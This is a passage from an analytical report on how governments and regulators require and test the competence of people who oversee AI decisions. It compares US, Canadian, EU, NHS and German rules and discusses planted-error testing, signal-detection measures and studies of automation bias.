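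FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers the April 2026 deadline. The news site contacted 28 agencies. The Department of Labor had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 90 high-impact uses in operation, after retiring four others or returning them to an earlier stage. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reclassified a records management system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same with two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory. The EPA's one remaining high-impact use still did not meet all the requirements, although the memorandum allows such a use to continue only under a waiver or as a pilot.

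Waivers were rare. The one that FedScoop describes in detail excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, though the Department of Energy did not classify the tool as high-impact. Agencies have a reason to prefer reclassifying a use as not high-impact, because that lifts all the requirements at once, while a waiver lifts only particular ones and needs a new certification every year. If OMB presumes that the use is high-impact, the agency must document its reasons for reclassifying it.

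The Department of Homeland Security has since given its chief AI officer wider discretion over its internal rules. A directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the officer waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions, as FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that the waivers need no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. The waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so the officer should still have to meet OMB's conditions before waiving training for operators of high-impact AI. Those conditions don't protect requirements that exist only in the department's own directive.

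### How human review can remove the training duty

The Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, interprets "a principal basis" in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). It advises agencies that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The official's own judgement then justifies the decision. A tool that screens résumés or recommends candidates can therefore fall outside the high-impact category, in which case M-25-21 does not require the agency to train the tool's operators.

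An agency can skip the training because it relies on the official's independent judgement, but an official who doesn't know how the tool fails is less likely to judge independently. If the tool overlooks experience that applicants gained in the armed forces, an official who knows this will look for that experience in the application, while one who doesn't may read the tool's summary first and then find little in the file to contradict it.

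OPM expects the official to consider the whole application, justify the decision from the underlying record, and be able to reach the same result from the source documents. The agency must treat the use as high-impact if officials "ratify AI outputs without independent review of the underlying record", or if the reasons an official records for an adverse decision merely restate the tool's. OPM also expects agencies to check the tool's accuracy by sampling. Its model form for recording a classification provides for a new decision if audits show that the review does not work as documented.

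These conditions are sensible, but most of the evidence that they are met is paperwork. A file that cites the right page of a résumé does not show whether the official would have rejected the applicant without the tool's advice. OPM does not require it, but an agency could find out by having officials decide some cases before they see the tool's output.

Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clearer instructions but criticised this part of the guidance. He told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026) that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still not be labelled high-impact. He said he had seen similar reasoning at several other agencies. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI are nearly the opposite, because under them human involvement does not affect a system's classification.

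M-25-21 prevails over OPM's interpretation if the two conflict, and OMB states there that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. OPM acknowledges this, and bases its exception on the official's independent justification rather than on the mere presence of a reviewer. The exception therefore depends on whether that justification is real, and the agency that wants to use the tool decides whether it is.

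### What vendors must supply

OMB's companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), requires contracts to ensure compliance with the minimum practices for high-impact AI, which include operator training. It does not oblige vendors to train anyone, so an agency can either require the vendor to provide a course or organise one itself. The memorandum covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025 and later renewals of older contracts.

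Vendors mostly have to supply information and access. For likely high-impact uses, an agency should require the vendor to provide enough information for the agency to complete its impact assessment. The contract must describe how the vendor tests the system, and the vendor must give the agency the access and time it needs for an independent evaluation. OMB also tells agencies to consider requiring notice before a vendor adds new features. This can help an agency prepare a training course, particularly if the test results show which cases the system gets wrong.

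An agency that evaluates a system independently must choose its own data, which should resemble real cases and be inaccessible to the vendor. It could also use this data to test operators. The benefits agency, for example, could give its caseworkers a few dozen of these cases, including some the system had flagged wrongly, and count how many wrong flags they rejected. OMB does not suggest this, and the memorandum's testing provisions cover only the system.

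A footnote in M-25-22 describes high-impact AI as AI whose output is "the primary basis" for a decision, whereas the governing definition, in M-25-21, uses "a principal basis". A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so a purchasing officer who reads only the footnote may apply too narrow a test and leave the necessary terms out of the contract.

Large language models have additional rules. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies had until 11 March 2026 to write the principles into their purchasing policies and give users a way to report outputs that violate them. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, vendors have to provide an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way for users to give feedback, and documentation of the model's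 training, risks and test scores. Operators who read the user guides may understand the system better. The memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for many agencies, introduced its own contract clause for language models on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contractors must report certain harmful changes within seven calendar days, such as a material change that makes outputs less truthful or weakens safeguards. These reports help an agency notice when its staff training no longer matches the model. The government, as the customer, can also suspend use of the model at any time, but an individual operator can do so only if the agency delegates that power.

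The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that contractors must provide guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how the agency sets up the model. The clause applies only if language-model functions are a material feature of the product and the model handles government data. It would not cover a conventional statistical model that scores benefit claims, even if the scores affected claimants more than a chatbot's output would.

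### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's training requirements depend on the effect of the decision. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since April 2019, covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or support the officials who make them. It also covers systems that follow fixed rules, which the American memorandum M-25-21 excludes from its definition of AI. A formula like Robodebt's, which averaged people's annual income, would probably fall under the Canadian directive but not under M-25-21.

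A department first fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its data and the decision. The answers produce a score, which places the system on one of four levels:

| Level | Expected effect of the decision | Training and documentation for staff | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | No specific requirement | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
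| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Documentation on how the system works | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | Documentation and completed training courses | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | Documentation, recurring courses and a means of verifying completion | A person must make the final decision |

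The directive also requires training to be adequate for employees to review, explain and oversee the system's decisions. This goal resembles OMB's, but the directive's level-specific duties are easier to check. An inspector can see whether an employee completed a course and, at Level IV, whether she repeated it. Completing or repeating a course does not show that she can recognise a wrong output, and the directive, unlike OMB, does not explicitly require an "assessment" of operators.

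Training and human involvement rise together at Level III, which makes sense because staff who must make the final decision need to know more about the system. But the requirements change sharply between levels, and the department's own answers to a questionnaire determine a system's level. Levels II and III meet at a score of about 50%, and a department that reports enough measures to reduce risk receives a 15% deduction. A system with an initial score of 55% can therefore drop from Level III to Level II, and the department then no longer needs to have a person make the final decision or have its staff complete a course. This is fair if the measures work, but if they are mostly not carried out, the system loses its human decision-maker without a matching reduction in risk.

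The directive provides some protection by requiring departments to publish the completed assessment and, from Level II upwards, to have qualified outside experts review the system. A Level III system needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board. A department that breaks the rules may face measures under the Financial Administration Act, but the directive has no close counterpart to the American duty to stop a non-compliant use.

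### The EU's model contract clauses

Public buyers in the EU can attach voluntary model clauses to their AI contracts. A community of public buyers, with support from the European Commission, published the current version in March 2025. It has a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter set for other AI. The clauses leave matters such as payment and liability to the main contract.

The full version turns the AI Act's product requirements into promises from the supplier to the buyer. The supplier must ensure that people can oversee the system effectively, and must take measures that enable them to do broadly what Article 14(4) describes. These measures may include training the buyer's staff, but the supplier doesn't have to run a course unless the parties agree on one. A careful buyer would specify who attends, which errors the course covers and what happens after an update.

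A contract can also make these promises binding before Article 14 applies. A city that signs the clauses in December 2026 can hold its supplier to them at once. The city can audit the supplier's compliance and, if the supplier breaks its promises, use the remedies in the main contract and national law, which might include withholding a payment or ending the contract.

The clauses cover the buyer's own duties less fully. The city will still have to assign competent overseers under Article 26(2) and give them authority and time. If the city fails to do so, a supplier that has delivered everything in the contract will not be to blame.

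### The NHS clinical safety officer

In England, two NHS standards covering health IT in general require organisations to name a clinical safety officer. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that put the software into use. The 2018 editions (version 4.2 of DCB0129 and version 3.2 of DCB0160) require the officer to be a suitably qualified and experienced clinician who holds a current registration with an appropriate professional body and knows how to manage risk in clinical settings. NHS England has since put both standards under review.

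The officer makes sure the organisation follows a process for managing clinical risk. The manufacturer of the chest-scan software, for example, records in a hazard log the ways the product could harm a patient, such as missing a tumour on a scan that a tired doctor then clears. The manufacturer estimates how likely and how serious each hazard is, reduces the risk, and explains in a safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable. Its officer reviews this work. The hospital then examines the hazards in its own setting, where night staff may be less experienced than the manufacturer assumed, and the hospital's officer reviews the result.

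The NHS enforces the requirement through its purchasing criteria. Since 2021, NHS organisations have used the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) to evaluate digital products before buying them. Suppliers must submit their safety case and hazard log, give the officer's name, profession and registration details, and show that the officer has had appropriate training. A supplier that can't satisfy the clinical safety part fails the assessment. The officer doesn't have to be an employee, so a small company can hire an outside clinician.

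Registration is the easiest of these competence requirements to check, because a buyer can look up a doctor or nurse in a public register within minutes. The officer examines the system and its risks, as a bank's model validator does, and may never see an individual patient's result, so she is not an overseer in the usual sense. Her registration shows that she is a clinician in good standing, and her training shows that she has studied risk management. The 2018 standards don't require her to understand machine learning, so she might accept a manufacturer's accuracy figures without asking whether the test patients resembled the hospital's.

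The standards indirectly affect the doctors who use the software. If the hazard log lists training as the way to prevent a mistake, the hospital must ensure that the training takes place and reduces the risk enough. This ties the content of training to a specific error more directly than the AI Act or M-25-21 does. For example, if the hazard is that doctors overlook tumours on unmarked scans, an hour of training on the software's menus would not address it.

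### The rules compared

The table sets out the same four points for each set of rules.

| Rules | Who must be competent | In what | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: M-25-21 | Operators of high-impact AI | Interpreting and acting on the output, managing risks | The agency, with reports to OMB | The agency must discontinue the use, unless it has a waiver or runs a pilot |
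| US: M-25-22 | No one in particular; vendors supply information and access | Not specified | The agency, as buyer | Remedies under the contract |
| Canada: the directive | Employees who review, explain or oversee decisions | How the system works, with courses from Level III | The department, with outside review from Level II | Possible measures by the Treasury Board |
| EU: model clauses for high-risk AI | The buyer's overseers, with the supplier's help | Broadly the abilities in Article 14(4) | The buyer, by audit | Remedies under the contract |
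| England: DCB0129 and DCB0160 | The clinical safety officers of the manufacturer and the health organisation | Clinical practice and risk management | The buyer for the supplier's officer, the health organisation for its own | The product may fail the purchasing assessment, or the organisation should not put it into use |

All of these rules leave most of the checking to the organisation that wants to use the system. That organisation has good reason to check the supplier's promises, because it bears the cost of a poor product, but it has less reason to check its own staff, because finding that they can't oversee the system would delay a project it has already paid for. Canada does the most to address this conflict of interest, by requiring approval from outside the department for a Level IV system. But that approval covers the system as a whole, and the Treasury Board doesn't have to test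 whether any particular employee can tell a right decision from a wrong one.

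## Which requirements can be tested

The table shows whether the main requirements in each set of rules can be tested. A requirement is testable if two inspectors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. The last column gives the most that passing an inspection would prove.

| Requirement | What an inspector could check | Record or performance | Would two inspectors agree? | What a pass would prove |
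|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(2): competent overseers | Training files, job descriptions, caseloads | Record, unless the deployer runs its own tests | Often not | The inspector found the evidence convincing |
| AI Act, Article 14(4): five abilities | The interface, the manual, trials with users | Both | On a stop button, yes; on awareness of automation bias, no | The product makes oversight possible |
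| AI Act, Article 14(5): two reviewers | The system's log | Record | On the number, yes; on their competence, no | Two people confirmed the match |
| AI Act, Article 4: AI literacy | Courses and materials | Record | Usually | The employer took some measure to support learning |
| Device rules: summative usability test | The manufacturer's test report | Performance of sample users | Not always, as there is no pass mark | People like the participants can use the interface |
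| FDA: independent review of software advice | Labelling and on-screen explanations | Mainly record | Not always | Clinicians can find the basis for the advice |
| Mammography: training and reading volumes | Certificates and logs | Record | Yes | The physician has experience |
| Utah's psychiatric drug pilot: agreement rates | Counts of agreement | Performance of physician and system together | Yes | The physician and the system agreed |
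| US bank guidance: effective challenge | Validation reports, changes to models | Record | Often not | Validators have had influence in the past |
| EU trading rules: staff knowledge | The firm's list of skills and its evaluations | Record | On whether they exist, yes | The firm applies its own standard |
| FINRA: Series 57 | The result | Written examination | Yes | The designer knew the market rules that day |
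| M-25-21: trained and assessed operators | Course records, results of the assessment | Record, or performance if the agency chooses | Often not | Depends on what the agency assessed |
| OPM: independent justification by an official | The reasons on file | Record | Often not | The official recorded reasons |
| Canada: courses at Levels III and IV | Completion records | Record | Yes | The employee finished the course |
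| EU model clauses: supplier's help with oversight | What the supplier delivered | Mainly record | If the contract is specific | The supplier kept its promises |
| NHS: clinical safety officer | The professional register, a training certificate | Record | Yes | A clinician in good standing has studied risk management |

Inspectors agree most readily on whether a rule has been met when it requires a document or a number. They would also agree on the result of a performance test with a fixed pass mark. None of these rules requires such a test for overseers, but an agency could choose one as its "assessment" under M-25-21.

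*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* describes options ranging from checklists to experiments. A checklist might include whether someone has told the overseer about over-reliance and whether the system has a stop button. It takes few resources, but an auditor who ticks every box may wrongly assume that the oversight works. An experiment can show whether the oversight works, but it requires people trained in research methods, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. The paper suggests combining the two, for example by running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. It also warns that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", especially if auditors accept justifications that an organisation came up with afterwards.

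The best kind of check also depends on the element of competence. Documents are good evidence of authority if they show that the overseer rejected outputs and the organisation then changed them. A written exam can test whether she knows what a fraud score of 80 means. Checking whether she still pays attention late in the working day requires measuring her performance.

### Planting errors in normal work

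Suppose the benefits agency wants to know whether its caseworkers catch wrong fraud flags. It first collects old flags that it now knows were right or wrong, for example because an investigation cleared the claimant. It changes the names and dates so that nobody recognises the cases, then adds a few of the wrong flags, unmarked, to each caseworker's daily queue. The software records whether she confirms or clears each one, and prevents the planted cases from stopping anyone's payments. It then shows her that the case was a test and whether she got it right.

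The agency also needs cases in which the flag was correct, because otherwise a caseworker could get a perfect score by clearing everything. It can plant these too, or use live cases once it is known whether the claims were fraudulent. Fraudulent claims that the system failed to flag would need a separate test, since they never reach her queue.

The share of planted errors affects the result. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) cites experiments in which people made fewer reports of prohibited items, both correct and mistaken, when such items were rare. If half the test cases contain an error but only one case in twenty does in normal work, the test will probably overstate the hit rate. Regular planting also makes errors more common, which may keep caseworkers more alert. If so, the score describes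 their work only while the agency keeps planting errors.

Such a test normally ends with the caseworker's decision. The agency could instead send some planted cases on to her manager for countersignature and count how many of her justified rejections he upholds. This would test her authority as well as her ability to spot errors.

### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and sensitivity

The hit rate (wrong outputs rejected) and the false-alarm rate (correct outputs rejected) both rise if an overseer simply becomes more suspicious, so neither rate alone shows whether she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise, separates this ability, known as sensitivity, from response bias, a person's general readiness to report a signal.

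*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Low sensitivity and response bias need different remedies. If a caseworker misses errors because she has no payslip to check, a better screen can raise her sensitivity, but it will not remove her bias towards confirming outputs if she fears her manager.

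The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −1.28 for 10%. An overseer with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate therefore has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. An overseer who rejects correct outputs at the same rate as wrong ones has a d′ of zero, even if she catches half the errors.

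A low d′ does not show why an overseer performed poorly. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which also treats monitoring as signal detection, notes that people may miss a cue because of a badly designed interface, too little time to look, or shortcomings in attention, motivation or training. The score therefore depends on the overseer's screen and workload as well as on the overseer, and it could change if she moved to another office.

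### How an overseer can add errors

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong, and the overseer with the d′ of 2.1 reviews them all. She rejects 400 of the wrong decisions and leaves 100, but she also overturns 950 (10%) of the 9,500 correct ones. If each of those becomes a wrong decision, her review raises the number of errors from 500 to 1,050.

A colleague with the same d′ who is more reluctant to reject would do better here, although she misses more than half of the system's errors:

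| | Ready to reject | Reluctant to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 42% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 1% |
| d′ | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| System errors left | 100 | 290 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 950 | 95 |
| Total errors, if every overturned output becomes wrong | 1,050 | 385 |

With an 80% hit rate, the first overseer would reduce the total only if her false-alarm rate stayed below 400 ÷ 9,500, or about 4.2%. The limit falls as the system improves. If only 1% of its decisions were wrong, the limit would be about 0.8%.

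In many jobs, a rejection leads to a second look instead of immediately reversing the decision. At an airport, for example, a screener's false alarm leads to a search of the bag. If a second reviewer checked all 1,350 of the first overseer's rejections and settled them correctly, only 100 errors would remain, but each rejection would need an extra review. Errors also differ in seriousness, and a hospital may accept several unnecessary follow-up scans to find one more cancer. A sensible pass mark would therefore cover both rates and account for what happens to a rejected output.

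Even d′ can mislead when two overseers differ in their readiness to reject. Sterchi and colleagues had 31 professional airport screeners inspect 128 X-ray images, half of which contained a prohibited item. When they told the screeners to be readier to reject a bag, d′ fell, although nothing suggested that the screeners had become worse at the job. The formula assumes that the evidence varies equally among harmless and dangerous bags, whereas prohibited items probably vary more because some are much harder to spot. After a second experiment with 124 screeners, Sterchi and colleagues recommended also calculating a measure called d_a:

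d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)], with s = 0.5

The two overseers in the table have the same d′, but by this measure the first scores about 1.9 and the second about 1.2. Detecting errors in benefit claims may not work like detecting knives in suitcases, so it is safer to report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate alongside any single score.

### How many planted errors are enough

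An overseer who catches 40 of 50 planted errors scores 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%, so her true detection rate could be considerably higher or lower. If the pass mark is 40, someone who catches 80% of errors in the long run would fail about 40% of the time, and someone who catches 70% would pass about 8% of the time.

If she catches 160 of 200 planted errors, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%. A caseworker who gets 120 flags a day, one in fifty of them a planted error, will see 50 planted errors in about 21 working days and 200 in about 83. An employer should therefore judge results over several months rather than from one bad week.

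### Airport screeners

Airports already test X-ray screeners with planted errors, a method called threat image projection. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets out the technical rules. The machine can add an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's real bag or show a stored image of a whole bag with a weapon inside. Each screener logs in with a unique identifier, and the system stores their responses for at least 12 months. The national authority must check that the images are realistic and the image library is up to date.

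The version of the European Commission regulation that applies in Britain requires employers to evaluate each screener every six months, give her the results and use them to plan her training. Employers can count the planted images as her regular training only if the library has at least 6,000 images of at least 1,500 different threat articles and she spends at least a third of her working hours on a machine that uses that library.

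*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must take remedial training and pass an image test before they return to work.

Screeners must also qualify before they start. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025), certification since January 2026 has included a theory test or interview, a practical test and, for those who operate X-ray equipment, a standardised image test. The images must vary in difficulty and cover every category of prohibited article relevant to the job. An institute that certifies screeners for the authority must be fully independent of their employers and, except in some practical tests, of their instructors. Screeners who don't recertify within a reasonable time, normally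 three months at most, lose the right to do the work.

QinetiQ's psychologists developed the first British standardised test of this kind in 2003 for the Department for Transport, according to the company's *National X-Ray Competency Test*. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a deployer judges the competence of its own overseers.

Baggage screening is unusually easy to test because the airport knows which weapons it planted. Screeners are also looking for weapons rather than a machine's mistakes. A hospital testing the people who oversee its AI would have to plant mistakes in the AI's output.

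### Forensic face examiners

Forensic face examiners compare photographs to judge whether they show the same person, sometimes as evidence for a court. Ideal Innovations (2023), an American training company, runs a proficiency test in which participants compare pairs of facial images. The organisers know who is in each photograph, so they know the right answers. The number of matching pairs is not fixed in advance, so participants cannot work out answers by elimination. The published results identify participants only by a random number that changes each round. Biometric Update's *Ideal Innovations begins online facial identification forensic proficiency testing* describes it as the first such test accredited by ANAB, an American accreditation body.

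An employer could give a similar test to the two people who must confirm a biometric match under Article 14(5), and the result would be better evidence of their skill than a course certificate. But ordinary pairs of photographs may be too easy, because a system that searches a large database tends to return people who look very much like the person being identified. The test should therefore include some of the system's own false matches.

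Skill with one kind of image doesn't guarantee skill with another, so a certificate for work with uncovered faces doesn't establish how accurate an examiner is with masked ones. Courts can hear evidence about masked faces, but nobody knew how accurate examiners were with them until Noyes (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face*, tested 61 examiners and 39 professional teams. The professionals had an advantage with masked faces too.

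Performance tests can also reveal ability in people who lack the usual qualifications. "Super-recognisers", who have an exceptional natural talent for recognising faces, matched the accuracy of trained examiners in an international proficiency test, although a record check would have excluded them. However, they made some of their mistakes with great confidence and were more inclined to declare a match, a bias that a single accuracy score would have hidden.

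### Technical supervisors in Germany

Germany relies on a detailed record check for the technical supervisors of driverless vehicles. The ordinance of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires register extracts, a certificate of good conduct, and a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. The supervisor must also have completed the manufacturer's training for the vehicle and hold a driving licence of the right class. Anyone with more than three penalty points counts as unreliable and cannot serve as a supervisor.

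Inspectors would rarely disagree about whether these requirements are met. The vehicle's keeper must report a change of personnel immediately. If the authority learns that the personnel conditions are no longer met, it must revoke its approval of the operating area, and the vehicle can no longer use its autonomous driving function on public roads there.

An engineering qualification is relevant to part of the supervisor's job. When a vehicle puts itself into a "minimal-risk condition", for example by stopping at the roadside, the supervisor must investigate why before letting it continue. But the qualification does not show how quickly she would notice a problem late on a Sunday night.

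The ordinance does require a performance test for the supervisor's assistants. With the keeper's consent, she may use assistants who have at least three years' professional experience with transport or motor vehicles. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year, including on significant changes to the vehicle, and the training ends with a practical test in which they deal with simulated malfunctions. The supervisor must also complete the manufacturer's training successfully, but the ordinance doesn't specify a practical test for her or require her to repeat the course, and her degree may be old.

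The digital industry association Bitkom (2022) objected to requiring a technical or academic qualification for assistants who help monitor large fleets. The current rule seems a reasonable alternative, because a yearly test with simulated faults is closer to the assistants' work than a degree would be.

### Objections to performance tests

Planted errors may not resemble real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected threat images from their own airport. About 34% of the images had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The average hit rate at the airport was 88%, and some of those hits may have been easy because the images looked fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the method still serves its purpose, since screeners found most images realistic.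 Better design could also help. Only 8% of the images with a threat inside baggage had one of these problems, compared with 65% with a threat among loose items in a tray.

An organization that uses an AI system can test overseers on the system's real mistakes instead of invented ones. But it can use only the mistakes that someone discovered, which are probably the more obvious ones. It could reduce this problem by thoroughly investigating a random sample of old decisions and adding the errors it finds to the test.

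In some jobs, nobody knows the right answer. A bank learns whether the borrowers it accepted repay their loans, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. The answer can also depend on which standard of fairness applies, as in the earlier hiring example. An employer can still test for indisputable errors, such as a misread payslip or a document from someone else's file, and can create test cases by adding such errors to correct ones. A good score would show that the overseer catches factual errors, but not that she would notice unfair treatment. A panel of experts could supply the answers for contested cases, although the test would then measure agreement with the panel.

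Test results can also go out of date when the model changes. After an update, the system may stop making its old errors and start making new ones, so overseers could do well on planted errors that no longer occur. Training certificates have the same weakness, but a performance test is easier to renew. The deployer can run its old test cases through the new version, keep those the system still gets wrong, and add new errors as it finds them. In the first weeks after an update, when the deployer knows few of the new errors, it could have experts recheck a larger sample of live decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* treats the right frequency of testing as an open problem, since staff changes may also require a new test. Planting errors continuously partly avoids the need to schedule tests, because each overseer's score is always fairly recent.

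Testing overseers with planted errors is also employee monitoring, which raises questions of employment law. In Germany, a works council normally has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff performance. EU data protection law applies to individual scores. An AI system that an employer uses to evaluate its overseers may itself be high-risk under the AI Act. In the United States, a test that excludes a disproportionate share of one racial group or sex can be unlawful unless the employer shows that the test is related to the job.

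Aviation shows that an employer can test staff continuously when the law provides for it. The AI Act does not expressly require such testing, so a deployer would have to argue that it needs the test scores to meet Article 26(2). Its case would be stronger if it told employees in general terms that it plants errors to test them, gave them their own results and responded to low scores with training before taking any disciplinary step.

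It could also report only a team's combined results. If ten caseworkers of similar ability together caught 400 of 500 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would be about 76% to 83%. An inspector could then judge the team's review without seeing individual scores. However, a caseworker who confirmed every flag might go unnoticed among nine careful colleagues.

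## Whether training makes overseers better at catching errors

An employer whose overseers miss planted errors will probably train them, and every rule that requires training assumes that it helps them catch errors. A direct test would randomly assign people to training or no training, give both groups the same mix of right and wrong outputs, and compare how well each group tells right from wrong. The main experiments each do only part of this. Some give trained people wrong advice but have no untrained group, others compare experts with beginners, and the most detailed evaluation of actual courses tests how well people compare faces without AI advice.

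"Training" can also mean different things. A doctor might take a course on how language models work, spend ten years becoming a radiologist, or practise on a system's past errors and find out which ones she missed.

### Courses on AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The physicians then had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. About 70% of the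 participants consulted the recommendations, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received faulty ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with faulty ones.

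Twenty hours of training did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice, but it may still have helped, because untrained physicians might have done worse. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can neither measure the effect of training nor show that training has none.

The trial also had no group that worked without AI. A physician who spotted all three errors would still have had to diagnose those patients herself, and might have scored lower than a colleague who was given the right answer. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect the lack of correct advice rather than automation bias. But other research suggests that wrong advice itself does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health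 professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to well below its level without AI.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) shows that a course can raise general AI literacy without much effect on a more specific skill. People who took part in a role-playing exercise about how language models learn scored higher on an AI literacy scale than a control group (55.2 against 51.4), and did better on understanding AI's concepts, advantages and disadvantages. Their scores for recognising persuasion by AI were almost the same as the control group's (5.53 against 5.42, p = 0.38). Employers who evaluate a course by testing people's AI literacy afterwards could therefore be misled, although the study did not test whether anyone caught errors.

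Teaching doctors how language models work may also solve only part of the problem, because they may give too much weight to advice from any source. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Warnings and displays

A warning about a particular case can help people who have already had AI training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. A random half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged assessments by three language models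 from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is good evidence that the cues helped, although the interval includes effects too small to matter much. It isn't evidence that the physicians became better at finding errors. A red light marks which recommendation to doubt, so a physician needs less skill to spot the problem. She might also just be relying on three more language models. If these models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light could be green even though the recommendation is wrong. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so its results can't separate their effects.

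More information on the screen does not always help. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied how much detail participants saw about an AI's advice, which was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode 30.5% of the advice, and about two-thirds of these overrides rejected correct advice. The table compares two of the display conditions, with the sensitivity measure d′ calculated from the published rates.

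| | Condition 1 | Condition 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice overridden (hit rate) | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct advice overridden (false-alarm rate) | 32.2% | 22.6% |
| d′ | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The display made people more willing to accept advice but hardly changed how well they could tell good advice from bad. An employer who looked only at the lower false-alarm rate would think the new display had improved oversight.

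*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar problem with AI agents that carry out computer tasks. In three user studies, people checked an agent's work. When they used the usual long list of its steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Faster checking is useful to an employer, but extra confidence is a drawback if people miss just as many errors.

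### Subject expertise

Experience in the subject does protect people to some extent. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each image to a category on a standard scale of suspicion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

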